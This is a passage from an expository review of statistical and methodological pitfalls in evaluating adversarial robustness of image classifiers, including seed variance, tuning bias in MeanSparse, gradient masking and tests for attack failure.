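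Variation can be larger under other threat models. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports variation of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs against an attacker who can change at most 20 pixels.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports by far the largest variation between seeds. Le and Cao trained ten small networks, identical except for the random seed, on handwritten digits and stopped each one at 99.4% accuracy. They then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an input alters the network's answer. At one perturbation limit, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3% of 100 inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

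Le and Cao also split the 100 inputs into two halves. Networks that did well on one half did well on the other, with correlations of at least 96.6%, so the differences between these networks were not due to the choice of digits. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so picking the best seed on one set of images did not guarantee a good result on another.

Their conclusion that training luck could account for most published improvements in certified robustness goes too far for adversarially trained models. The networks they tested had only ordinary training, which does nothing to make robustness consistent from run to run, and the verifier measures only what it can prove within five minutes per input. The standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.18 points are a better guide here, although they come from much smaller networks than the leading models.

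Comparing a post-processed model with its base model removes the variation between training runs, because both contain the same trained weights and a lucky run raises both scores. A comparison with another group's network still includes this variation. If each network's accuracy varies by 0.18 points, the difference between two of them varies by 0.26, and training luck alone can easily produce gaps of up to half a point.

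### Software and numerical precision

Croce and colleagues noticed that one model's accuracy on unmodified ImageNet photographs varied by up to 0.16 points between versions of the PyTorch software. That is eight images out of 5,000, twice the margin of the claimed ImageNet record. They suspect the versions resize photographs slightly differently, and they fixed the versions used for the benchmark. They saw no such effect on the other datasets and expect the ranking to be unaffected.

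An evaluator can remove most of this error by running both models on the same software and hardware, instead of copying the base model's score from a leaderboard and testing only the processed model.

Rounding could still affect the two models differently. If a feature is almost exactly at the edge of MeanSparse's band, a tiny rounding error can determine whether the operator outputs the mean or leaves the value unchanged. The base model has no such jumps. The effect is probably small, since few features are that close to an edge, and measuring it would take only a second run at higher precision.

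Rounding errors can affect formal proofs too. Le and Cao cite a benchmark on floating-point errors in which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

### The choice of base model

Testing more images on one network can't show whether a method also helps other networks. *MeanSparse* claims gains of 1.57, 1.01, 2.11, 2.56 and 2.31 points on five base models. They average 1.91 points, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between models, so the choice of base model matters several times more here than the training seed did in the ResNet-18 reruns.

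With five models, the standard error of the average gain is 0.28 points. A t-test, which allows for the small number of models, gives a probability of about 0.2% that such a consistent gain would arise by chance. This calculation is rough because the models come from different datasets and threat models, but it confirms that the gain wasn't a chance result from one network. It can't rule out the bias, which could affect all five results.

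Testing a method on several base models is still a good way to judge how widely it works, provided the paper reports the results for all of them, because choosing the best result afterwards introduces its own bias.

### How papers report uncertainty

Robustness papers often give no error bars. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed reports a confidence interval, though most of the improvements those papers claim are much larger than one or two points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) answers "No" to the checklist question on whether it reports error bars or significance tests, and gives no reason.

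Some recent work does better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses McNemar's test to compare models that classify the same 1,445 prompts, and lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.11% to account for its 45 comparisons. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated tool for robustness testing, reports variation over five seeds and bootstrap intervals.

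*ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, is the most careful of these. It uses the exact version of McNemar's test and reports the variation between attack seeds separately from the sampling error. It also avoids the common mistake of treating every result as independent. Running three seeds on 713 images gives 2,139 results but only 713 independent images, so that mistake would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.7.

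*ARMOR++* takes a majority vote over its three seeds, so an attack that succeeds in only one of the three runs counts as a failed attack. This rule would not suit robust accuracy, which is a worst-case measure.

A post-processing paper could support all of these calculations by publishing one line per test image, showing whether each model, base and processed, withstood the attack. AutoAttack already determines this for every image, so it would take no further computation. Anyone could then count the images on which only one of the models withstood the attack, and an outside attacker could see which of the newly "robust" images to try first.

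## How does selection inflate a reported gain?

McNemar's test assumes that researchers picked the two models before looking at the test results. But researchers often try several versions and publish the one that scored best, which inflates the reported gain. They may be tuning on the test images, publishing only their successes, or tuning against the attack. The first two usually add little to the gain and would show up in a test on new images. Tuning against the attack can add several points without showing up in such a test.

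### Tuning on the test images

The MeanSparse operator has one setting, $\alpha$, which determines how wide a band around each channel's mean it flattens. *MeanSparse* describes a search for the value that gives the highest robustness while preserving accuracy on unmodified images. The description doesn't mention a validation set, meaning images reserved for such choices. But the paper does publish the whole search, which few papers do. These are the results for the RaWideResNet on CIFAR-10 under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in percent:

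| $\alpha$ | Test images, unmodified | Test images, attacked | Gain | Training images, attacked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 93.27 | 73.87 | | 93.44 | |
| 0.15 | 93.27 | 74.40 | +0.53 | 93.69 | +0.25 |
| 0.20 | 93.26 | 74.52 | +0.65 | 93.75 | +0.31 |
| 0.25 | 93.24 | 74.74 | +0.87 | 93.71 | +0.27 |
| 0.30 | 93.17 | 74.63 | +0.76 | 93.49 | +0.05 |
| 0.35 | 93.04 | 74.55 | +0.68 | 93.12 | −0.32 |
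| 0.40 | 92.88 | 73.90 | +0.03 | 92.48 | −0.96 |
| 0.45 | 92.60 | 73.36 | −0.51 | 91.37 | −2.07 |
| 0.50 | 92.37 | 72.37 | −1.50 | 89.76 | −3.68 |

Test accuracy under attack peaks at $\alpha = 0.25$, a gain of 0.87 points. Some of that gain could be luck, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

Suppose all eight settings were equally good, and each measured gain had an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest measured gain would then exceed the true gain by $1.42\,\sigma$ on average. With a sampling error of 0.19 points, as in the invented split of discordant images earlier, this excess is 0.27 points. Even if the operator didn't improve robustness at all, the best of its eight settings would typically show a gain of about a quarter of a point.

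The real errors are not independent, though, because all eight settings modify the same network and face the same images. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of setting $i$ is

$$e_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\;c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;d_i\right)$$

where $c$ is common to all settings and $d_i$ belongs to one of them. The common part moves all eight scores together, so it can't help one setting beat the others, and on average it is zero. Only the individual parts matter, and the expected excess shrinks to $1.42\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For $\sigma = 0.19$, the best of several equally good settings exceeds the true gain by these amounts, in points:

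| Settings tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Neighbouring values of $\alpha$ flatten nearly the same features, so their results are probably highly correlated. The three widest bands are also clearly worse than the rest, which leaves fewer values that could plausibly have come out best. Luck in choosing $\alpha$ therefore probably added about a tenth of a point.

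Choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy on the training images gives a second estimate of the inflation. The choice would have been 0.20, with a reported test gain of 0.65 points instead of 0.87. The difference of 0.22 points is a rough upper bound on what choosing by test accuracy added, since 0.25 may really be slightly better than 0.20. The difference is similar for a WideResNet-70-16 in the same table. Its training accuracy is highest at 0.15, which gains 0.47 points on the test images, while the best setting for those images gains 0.67.

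*MeanSparse* answers the suspicion of overfitting by citing the rise on the training images, which is a good argument. The gain there is smaller in percentage points, but there is less room for improvement, since the base model fails on only 6.56% of attacked training images, compared with 26.13% of attacked test images. The best setting removes about 5% of the failures on training images and 3% of those on test images, so the gain isn't specific to the 10,000 test images.

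But both columns come from the same attack on the same operator. If the flat band blocks APGD's gradient on a test image, it does the same on a training image. The comparison therefore can't show whether the operator made the network more robust or only made APGD weaker.

### Choosing a training checkpoint

Designers may have used the test images even before post-processing began. For its ResNet-18 experiments, *MeanSparse* trained each network for 200 epochs, tested it after every epoch, and kept the version with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set.

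Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) give a good reason not to keep the last version. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they found that adversarially trained networks become more robust during training and then much less so, which they call robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy under PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the network kept improving on its training images. On ImageNet, further training reduced a public model's robust accuracy at 4/255 from 37.3% to 14.5%.

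A researcher who compares the best checkpoint of a new method with the final checkpoint of an old one can report a gain of several points that comes only from the choice of epoch. Something similar happened with TRADES. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint that did well on the test set, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it reached only 49.4%. When they chose the checkpoint for ordinary PGD training in the same way as the reported TRADES result, with the same architecture and attack, it reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all the newer training algorithms.

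They also set aside 1,000 training images, stopped training a ResNet-18 when accuracy on those images was best, and got 53.1% on the test set. The checkpoint with the best test accuracy had 53.3%. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set therefore inflated the result by about 0.2 points in this run, though some of that difference may come from the small validation set picking a slightly worse epoch. This is negligible next to the eight points that robust overfitting can take away, but it is a fifth of a claimed one-point gain.

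Most of this bias cancels for post-processing. *MeanSparse* picked the checkpoint by the base network's accuracy, and the processed network inherits the same weights, so it benefits from the same luck. If anything, this choice favours the base network. The bias would matter if the base and processed networks came from different checkpoints, each picked separately.

### Publishing the successes

Selection also happens between research groups. Suppose twenty groups each try a modification that does nothing, and each tests it once on the same benchmark. With independent errors of 0.19 points, the best of the twenty will show a gain of about 0.35 points, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will find a gain that is significant at the usual 5% level. Groups whose modifications failed have little reason to publish, so readers may see only the significant result.

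Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded the published post-processing methods, but selection within a single paper is easier to see. *MeanSparse* gives three of its record results in the abstract. The main text also reports an AutoAttack result of 71.41% for the WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. That is 0.72 points above the base model, a smaller gain than any of the five discussed so far.

Designers who want to set a record apply their method to the leading model, whose score is usually a little too high because of luck with the test images. This luck inflates the record but hardly affects the gain, for the same reason as with checkpoints.

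### How badly do researchers overfit shared test sets?

In theory, reusing a test set could do far more damage than the table of expected maxima shows, because people can combine what they learn from many scores. If a test has 10,000 yes-or-no labels and submissions are made by tossing coins, the best of 100 submissions will score about 51.3%. But someone who knows nothing about the images can reverse every submission that scored below 50%, take a majority vote over all 100, and score about 53%. With 900 submissions, the same method will score about 59%.

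Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that on an ordinary leaderboard this kind of error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Their Ladder mechanism announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant can't build on small fluctuations. The worst-case error then grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the mechanism that still allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

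RobustBench couldn't enforce such a rule, because the images, labels and attack are public and anyone can compute scores on their own. Researchers could follow it voluntarily, but the four-image ImageNet record suggests that they don't always do so.

In practice, overfitting is much milder than the theory allows. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and uses another part for the final ranking. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared results on the two parts across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt saw the same in the one Kaggle competition they examined.

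One exception is a contest on Higgs boson data, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), in which a team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. Its public score peaked sharply at the chosen setting, while its score on the hidden data did not. The MeanSparse curve looks different because the gain on the test images is above half a point everywhere from 0.15 to 0.35.

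The best evidence on CIFAR-10 itself comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 2,000 new images from the same source as the original ones, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested models from a decade of research on them. They split the drop in accuracy $A$ into three parts:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - A_{D})}_{\text{fitting the old images}} + \underbrace{(A_{D} - A_{D'})}_{\text{harder new images}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

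Here $A_D$ is a model's accuracy on the whole population from which the old test set was drawn, and $A_{D'}$ is its accuracy on the population from which the new one was drawn. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points. The newest models lost the least, but they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, because the most tuning had gone into them. One older network fell from 93.5% to 85.2% and the best model from 98.4% to 95.5%, so a lead of 4.9 points grew to 10.3. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones.

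Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are harder. They suggest that overfitting stayed small either because researchers may implicitly behave like the Ladder or because the models people train may be too similar to exploit the test set much. They concede that they would have missed a drop of the same size for every model. Harder images also widen the accuracy gaps between models, so a ratio above 1 doesn't rule out modest overfitting to the old images.

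There is less evidence for robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on Recht's new images and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the old test set also did better on the new one. This supports the broad ranking of models, but it can't settle a claimed gain of one point. With 2,000 images, the sampling error of the difference between a base model and its processed copy is about 0.4 points, which is larger than the bias that tuning is likely to cause. The comparison also predates MeanSparse and the other recent record claims.

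Robust accuracy is probably no more prone to this problem than ordinary accuracy, because it takes so long to test. One AutoAttack run on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network took Croce and colleagues 11.8 hours on a single GPU, which discourages anyone from trying a thousand settings. Together with the checkpoint experiment and the *MeanSparse* scan, this long testing time suggests that tuning on the test images adds a bias of perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 points.

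### Tuning against a fixed attack

This reassuring evidence doesn't address a bias that affects only robust accuracy. Accuracy on unmodified images is a count of correct predictions, but measured robust accuracy also includes the attack shortfall, which is the images that the attack could have broken but didn't. A search for the highest score therefore favors a larger shortfall just as much as better robustness.

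For a component with a setting $\alpha$, the measured gain over the base model $b$ is

$$M(\alpha) - M_b = \bigl(R(\alpha) - R_b\bigr) + \bigl(S(\alpha) - S_b\bigr)$$

and the designer sees only the left-hand side. Here is an invented example, in percent, of an operator that slightly harms robustness and also blocks gradients:

| $\alpha$ | True robust accuracy | Attack shortfall | Measured accuracy |
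|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 71.0 | 0.1 | 71.1 |
| 0.1 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 71.6 |
| 0.2 | 70.6 | 1.5 | 72.1 |
| 0.3 | 70.1 | 2.2 | 72.3 |
| 0.4 | 69.3 | 2.6 | 71.9 |

The search selects 0.3, with a measured gain of 1.2 points. The true gain is −0.9, and the best choice would have been to leave the model unchanged. The problem can't be seen from the shape of the measured curve, which rises and falls smoothly, as it would for a useful operator with a real optimum. The curve peaks where widening the band slightly would reduce true robustness by as much as it would raise measured robustness through missed adversarial examples.

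One of the *MeanSparse* scans would fit this pattern. For a ConvNeXt-L network on ImageNet, accuracy under APGD rose from 60.28% to 62.32% and was highest at the widest band tried, 0.50, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 78.02% to 76.90%. A wider band sets more slopes to zero, so an attack that follows those slopes should do steadily worse, although a real improvement could produce the same curve.

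Tuning against the attack is more dangerous than tuning on the images because there is more variation to exploit. The formula for the best of several tries applies to both. If the measured gains of ten useless layers differ only by sampling error, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, the best layer will show a gain of about 0.3 points. If AutoAttack's shortfall also varies between the layers, with a standard deviation of one point, the best layer will seem to beat the average by more than 1.5 points. That much variation is plausible because the known shortfalls in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table range from zero to 11.1 points, with the largest for the k-winners-take-all network.

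Croce and colleagues foresaw this risk, which they call "overadaptation" to AutoAttack, and invite outside attacks partly because of it. They note a similar problem with attacks, some of which may have been fitted to the two adversarially trained models that researchers kept testing them on. On one of these models, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points.

### Why new images don't help and a new attack might

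Fresh test images remove the luck in $M(\alpha)$ but not $S(\alpha)$, which is a bias rather than a sampling error. Evaluating the models with AutoAttack on Recht's test set therefore can't reveal $S(\alpha)$. The training images in the *MeanSparse* scan couldn't reveal it either, since they were in effect a second test set.

A new attack has its own shortfall, but the designer didn't choose the setting to make that shortfall large. The new attack helps only if it doesn't share the old one's weakness. *MeanSparse* reports its scan of $\alpha$ under APGD with cross-entropy and its record results under AutoAttack, which begins with the same attack. The paper notes that APGD and AutoAttack gave almost the same accuracy and takes this as a reason to use APGD, which is faster. That is sensible for tuning, but the close agreement also means that AutoAttack was hardly an independent check. BPDA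 was an independent check because it doesn't rely on the operator's own gradients.

### Keeping the choice apart from the result

The usual remedy for tuning on the test set is a validation split, which Rice and colleagues urge the field to use. This is difficult for post-processing because the base model has typically trained on all the available training images. In the scan, the model was far more robust on those images than on new ones, and tuning on them favoured a smaller $\alpha$. Designers can instead choose the setting on 1,000 of the test images and report accuracy on the other 9,000, which increases the sampling error by only about 5%. They could also tune on Recht's 2,000 images and keep the standard test set for the result. A small tuning set makes the choice less precise, but where the curve is as flat as MeanSparse's, a slightly wrong choice has little effect on accuracy.

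Fixing the setting in advance avoids the problem. *MeanSparse* could have done this using its ResNet-18 experiments, where $\alpha = 0.20$ raised measured accuracy for all six activation functions tested, by 1.05 to 2.84 points. The same value gives a gain of 0.65 points on the RaWideResNet under APGD. Readers would then not need to worry about how many other settings had been tried, but they would still have reason to question the attack.

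If designers search, they should report every setting they tried, as *MeanSparse* did for $\alpha$, along with choices that are easier to forget, such as where to insert the component and which variants they dropped. *MeanSparse* also tried bands centred on zero, which scored higher under attack (52.08% at best, against 51.36%) but lost more accuracy on unmodified images. Each comparison like this is another chance for the attack's weaknesses to influence the design.

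The remedy for tuning against the attack is to hold back another attack, just as one holds back images. The designers freeze the model, publish its weights, and only then run an attack that played no part in any decision and obtains its gradients in a different way. They run the same attack on the base model. If they later revise the component, they have to test the revised model with another new attack.

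## How can a reader check whether the attack failed rather than the model held?

Several simple tests compare an attack's result with a known expectation, such as a score that must be zero or a second attack that should do worse. Failing a test shows that the attack missed adversarial examples, but passing is much weaker evidence that the attack worked, because each test detects only some kinds of failure.

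### Unlimited changes

If the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 255/255, any picture can become any other picture. The true robust accuracy is then zero, so if the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has failed.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this failure in ordinary classifiers without any defence. They trained six types of model to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then ran APGD on 1,000 images that each model had classified correctly. They used two losses, the usual cross-entropy and the difference between the two classes' scores, which is the numerator of the DLR loss. These are the accuracies that remained for three of the models, in percent:

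| Model | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Score difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | Score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
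| | Score difference | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

The cause was the rounding of overconfident probabilities described earlier. A ResNet-20's gradient became zero on an image with scores of 49.2 and −48.6 for the two classes, while a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. When the attack used the score difference as its loss, accuracy at 255/255 fell to zero for every model.

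Readers can also spot a fault in the second ResNet-20's results without running anything. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the limit grows from 4/255 to 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still use every smaller one. The true figure at 16/255 is therefore at most 16.8%.

An attack that fails the test with unlimited changes may still give the right result at the usual limit. On the VGG-16, the cross-entropy attack fails badly at 255/255, but the two losses agree to within 0.3 points at every smaller limit in the table.

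Passing the test doesn't show that the result is right. MeanSparse would probably pass because very large changes to the image push many features out of their flat bands, and the gradient works again outside them. The flat bands weaken the attack at 8/255, where more features stay inside them.

### Comparing one attack with another

More steps and restarts should lower accuracy only a little once an attack has nearly converged. An attack that uses gradients should also beat one that only queries the model for its scores, because it has more information. For the same reason, an attack on the processed model should beat adversarial examples computed on its base model. If any of these expectations does not hold, the lower accuracy is a better upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

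Räber and colleagues provide a good example of how the comparisons complement each other. They attacked two of the compression defences described earlier, placed in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Accuracies are in percent:

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73 | 61.72 |
| Examples computed on the classifier alone | 48.76 | 59.80 |
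| True gradient of the whole model | 78.84 | 35.88 |
| BPDA with the identity as substitute | 10.94 | 56.36 |
| BPDA with a trained substitute | 0.98 | 47.62 |

Examples made without any knowledge of Hyperprior lowered accuracy by 30 points more than an attack on the complete model did, which is a clear sign that this second attack failed. Adding steps would not have revealed the failure, because more steps don't fix a useless gradient. In a separate run on 5,000 images, accuracy was still 78.92% after 400 steps.

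For CRDR, by contrast, the attack on the complete model beat the transferred examples by 24 points, as it should. But the runs with more steps, described earlier, show that the attack had not converged.

Comparing gradient attacks with Square Attack, a query-based attack, exposed the gradient masking in SODEF but not in MeanSparse. The comparison works only if the query-based attack is strong enough to make the base model misclassify many images.

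### Six indicators of a failed attack

Some failures leave traces in the attack's own progress. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six of them into automatic tests:

| Indicator | It fires when | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | average the gradient over many copies |
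| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | an image fools the substitute model but not the real one | a better substitute or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with unlimited changes | a different loss |

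The third indicator came from a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. All four returned the attack's last image, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

At least one indicator fired for each of seven defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. After the evaluations were repaired as suggested, the defences' accuracy fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. No indicator fired on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy. Each evaluation used only 100 images, which is enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy but far too few to measure a gain of one or two percentage points.

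The 9% figure was for a k-winners-take-all network, and two indicators still fired after the repairs. They were probably correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced another such network's accuracy almost to zero by using ten times as many copies in the average.

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six published robust models, five of them from RobustBench. With no limit on the size of the changes, it failed on 2 to 10 of the 10 images tried per model. They conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable, which goes too far for the RobustBench models. Attacks of other designs have lowered the AutoAttack figures of ordinary adversarially trained networks by only about a tenth of a point, and an attack can fail at 255/255 and still work at smaller limits, as with VGG-16. Failure without a limit is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't measure the error at 8/255.

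Two of the indicators are hard to interpret for post-processing. The first requires the entire gradient to be zero, but MeanSparse blocks only part of it, so the indicator probably wouldn't trigger. The other, transfer failure, can trigger even when an added component really makes the model more robust, because some images that fool the base model will then no longer fool the processed one.

### Planting adversarial examples that the attack ought to find

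A more direct approach is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, call their version the binarization test, because it replaces the model's many classes with two. For each test image it works like this:

1. Draw random altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted set and others exactly at its limit.
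2. Run all the copies through the model up to its last layer and record their internal features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the attack on this two-class model, starting from the original image.

Every copy at the limit is an adversarial example by construction, because it is a permitted change and the new model puts it in the other class. An attack that finds no adversarial example has therefore failed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries. If random search succeeds almost as often, the planted examples are too easy to find, and the score is weak evidence that the attack works.

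The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. One attack scored 0.04, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in its code. Some of the model's layers kept updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model. After the researchers froze these layers and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

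For defences that also try to detect attacks, the test has a second, inverted version in which the attack must find a planted example that the detector rejects. This reveals attacks that ignore the detector. On one such defence, the original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

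Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because its two-class model classifies every starting image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

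The test gets harder as the new decision boundary moves closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that had reduced one defence's robust accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they moved the boundary closer, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack never reaches that point, or if random search does about as well at that difficulty, the attack fails the test.

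The test suits operators like MeanSparse, which stay in place when someone replaces the last layer. A mixture like MixedNUTS, which combines two models' outputs through a nonlinear formula, would need its own version of the test.

Passing the test may not be enough to confirm a gain of 1.5 points. The largest MeanSparse model classifies 9,360 unmodified test images correctly. AutoAttack broke 1,832 of them, and adding BPDA raised this to 2,050. AutoAttack therefore found adversarial examples for at most 89% of the images that have one. If the planted examples were equally hard to find, AutoAttack would score about 0.89 and fail. But an attack that scored exactly 0.95 could still miss about 100 of the 2,050 images, which is about one percentage point of robust accuracy. For a small claimed gain, the reader should run the test on both models and treat a lower score on the processed model as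 a warning, even if both scores are above 0.95.

### The same attack in different software

The same attack can vary in strength between libraries because they implement it differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image.

They measured how close each attack came to the best result that all the attacks achieved together. First they plotted a model's accuracy against the perturbation limit. The better the attack, the faster this curve falls and the smaller the area under it. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on unmodified images, $\varepsilon_0$ the limit at which the combined attacks break every image, and $A$ the area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, an attack's optimality is

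$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 1$ and areas of 0.45 for the attack and 0.30 for the combination, the ratio is $(0.9 - 0.45)/(0.9 - 0.30) = 0.45/0.60$, or 75%. Cinà and colleagues average this ratio over several models.

For APGD it varied enormously:

| Dataset and norm | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version |
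|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sum of absolute changes | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) |
| CIFAR-10, largest change | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART library) |
| ImageNet, largest change | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

Cinà and colleagues traced the first gap to a default setting in the ART library, which starts APGD from five random points instead of one. These starts used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could search the smaller limits. For the ImageNet gap, they note that the original code used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used the DLR loss.

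A 20-point gap in optimality doesn't translate into a 20-point gap in robust accuracy at 8/255. Part of the optimality gap comes from the cap, which penalises restarts that would help an attacker with more time. But gaps this large between versions of one algorithm mean that a comparison should use the same code, version, loss and settings for the base and the processed model, and that a paper should report these rather than only naming APGD.

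### Can a proof settle the dispute?

These tests can expose a weak attack, but they cannot rule out the existence of adversarial examples. Doing so requires a lower bound on robust accuracy, which two kinds of method provide.

Exact verification accounts for every permitted change to the input. With the common ReLU activation, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. The verifier can treat a unit as linear if no permitted change switches it between these two cases. Otherwise it has to consider both, so 50 such units allow up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. Good verifiers exclude most of these by computing bounds on whole groups of them, but the problem still grows quickly with network size.

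The testing tool in *Auto-ART* supports this kind of verification for networks with fewer than a million weights, but the leading CIFAR-10 models have hundreds of millions. *Auto-ART* also cites a benchmark that found bugs in three established verifiers.

A proof could settle a claimed gain of 1.5 points on a small network, such as the five-layer one on RobustBench whose upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet. But such networks are too inaccurate for anyone to post-process them to set a record.

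Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct class wins with a probability of at least $p > \tfrac12$ on each noisy copy, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The probability has to be estimated from a sample, which limits the radius. The larger of the two sample sizes that *Auto-ART* offers is 1,000 copies. Even if all 1,000 get the right class, the most that can be claimed at a confidence of 99.9% is $p \ge 0.001^{1/1000}$, or 0.993, which gives a radius of about $2.46\,\sigma$.

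This is adequate for the Euclidean limit of 0.5, which needs $\sigma$ of about 0.2. But the limit of 8/255 on the largest change allows Euclidean lengths of up to 1.74. Covering that would take $\sigma$ of about 0.71 on pixel values from 0 to 1, enough noise to obscure the picture. Even with 100,000 copies per image, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.46.

The certificate also applies to the majority vote, so it could show that a smoothed version of the processed model is robust, but the dispute is about the unsmoothed model that someone proposes to use. Zimmermann and colleagues remark that certified defences don't yet reach the robustness of adversarial training. A certificate for a large model is therefore usually far below both disputed scores, too low to prove a gain.

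### Automating the evaluation

Checking every claim by hand takes expert time, so several projects try to automate it. Adaptive AutoAttack, which Pintor and colleagues discuss, searches over many attack settings and losses. It finds more adversarial examples than AutoAttack but needs much more computation.

*Auto-ART* checks for gradient masking before it runs the full attacks. It reports a detection rate of 92%, but that rate comes from 12 known cases of masking that were also used to choose the detection threshold, so the rate on new cases could be much lower. All the image experiments used CIFAR-10.

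The detector looks unsuitable for MeanSparse in particular. One of its three signals fires when the average gradient is large, but a layer with zero slopes tends to make that average smaller. Another requires a gap of more than 15 percentage points between gradient-based and query-based attacks, which is ten times the size of the disputed gain. *Auto-ART* also lists non-differentiable components as a weakness.

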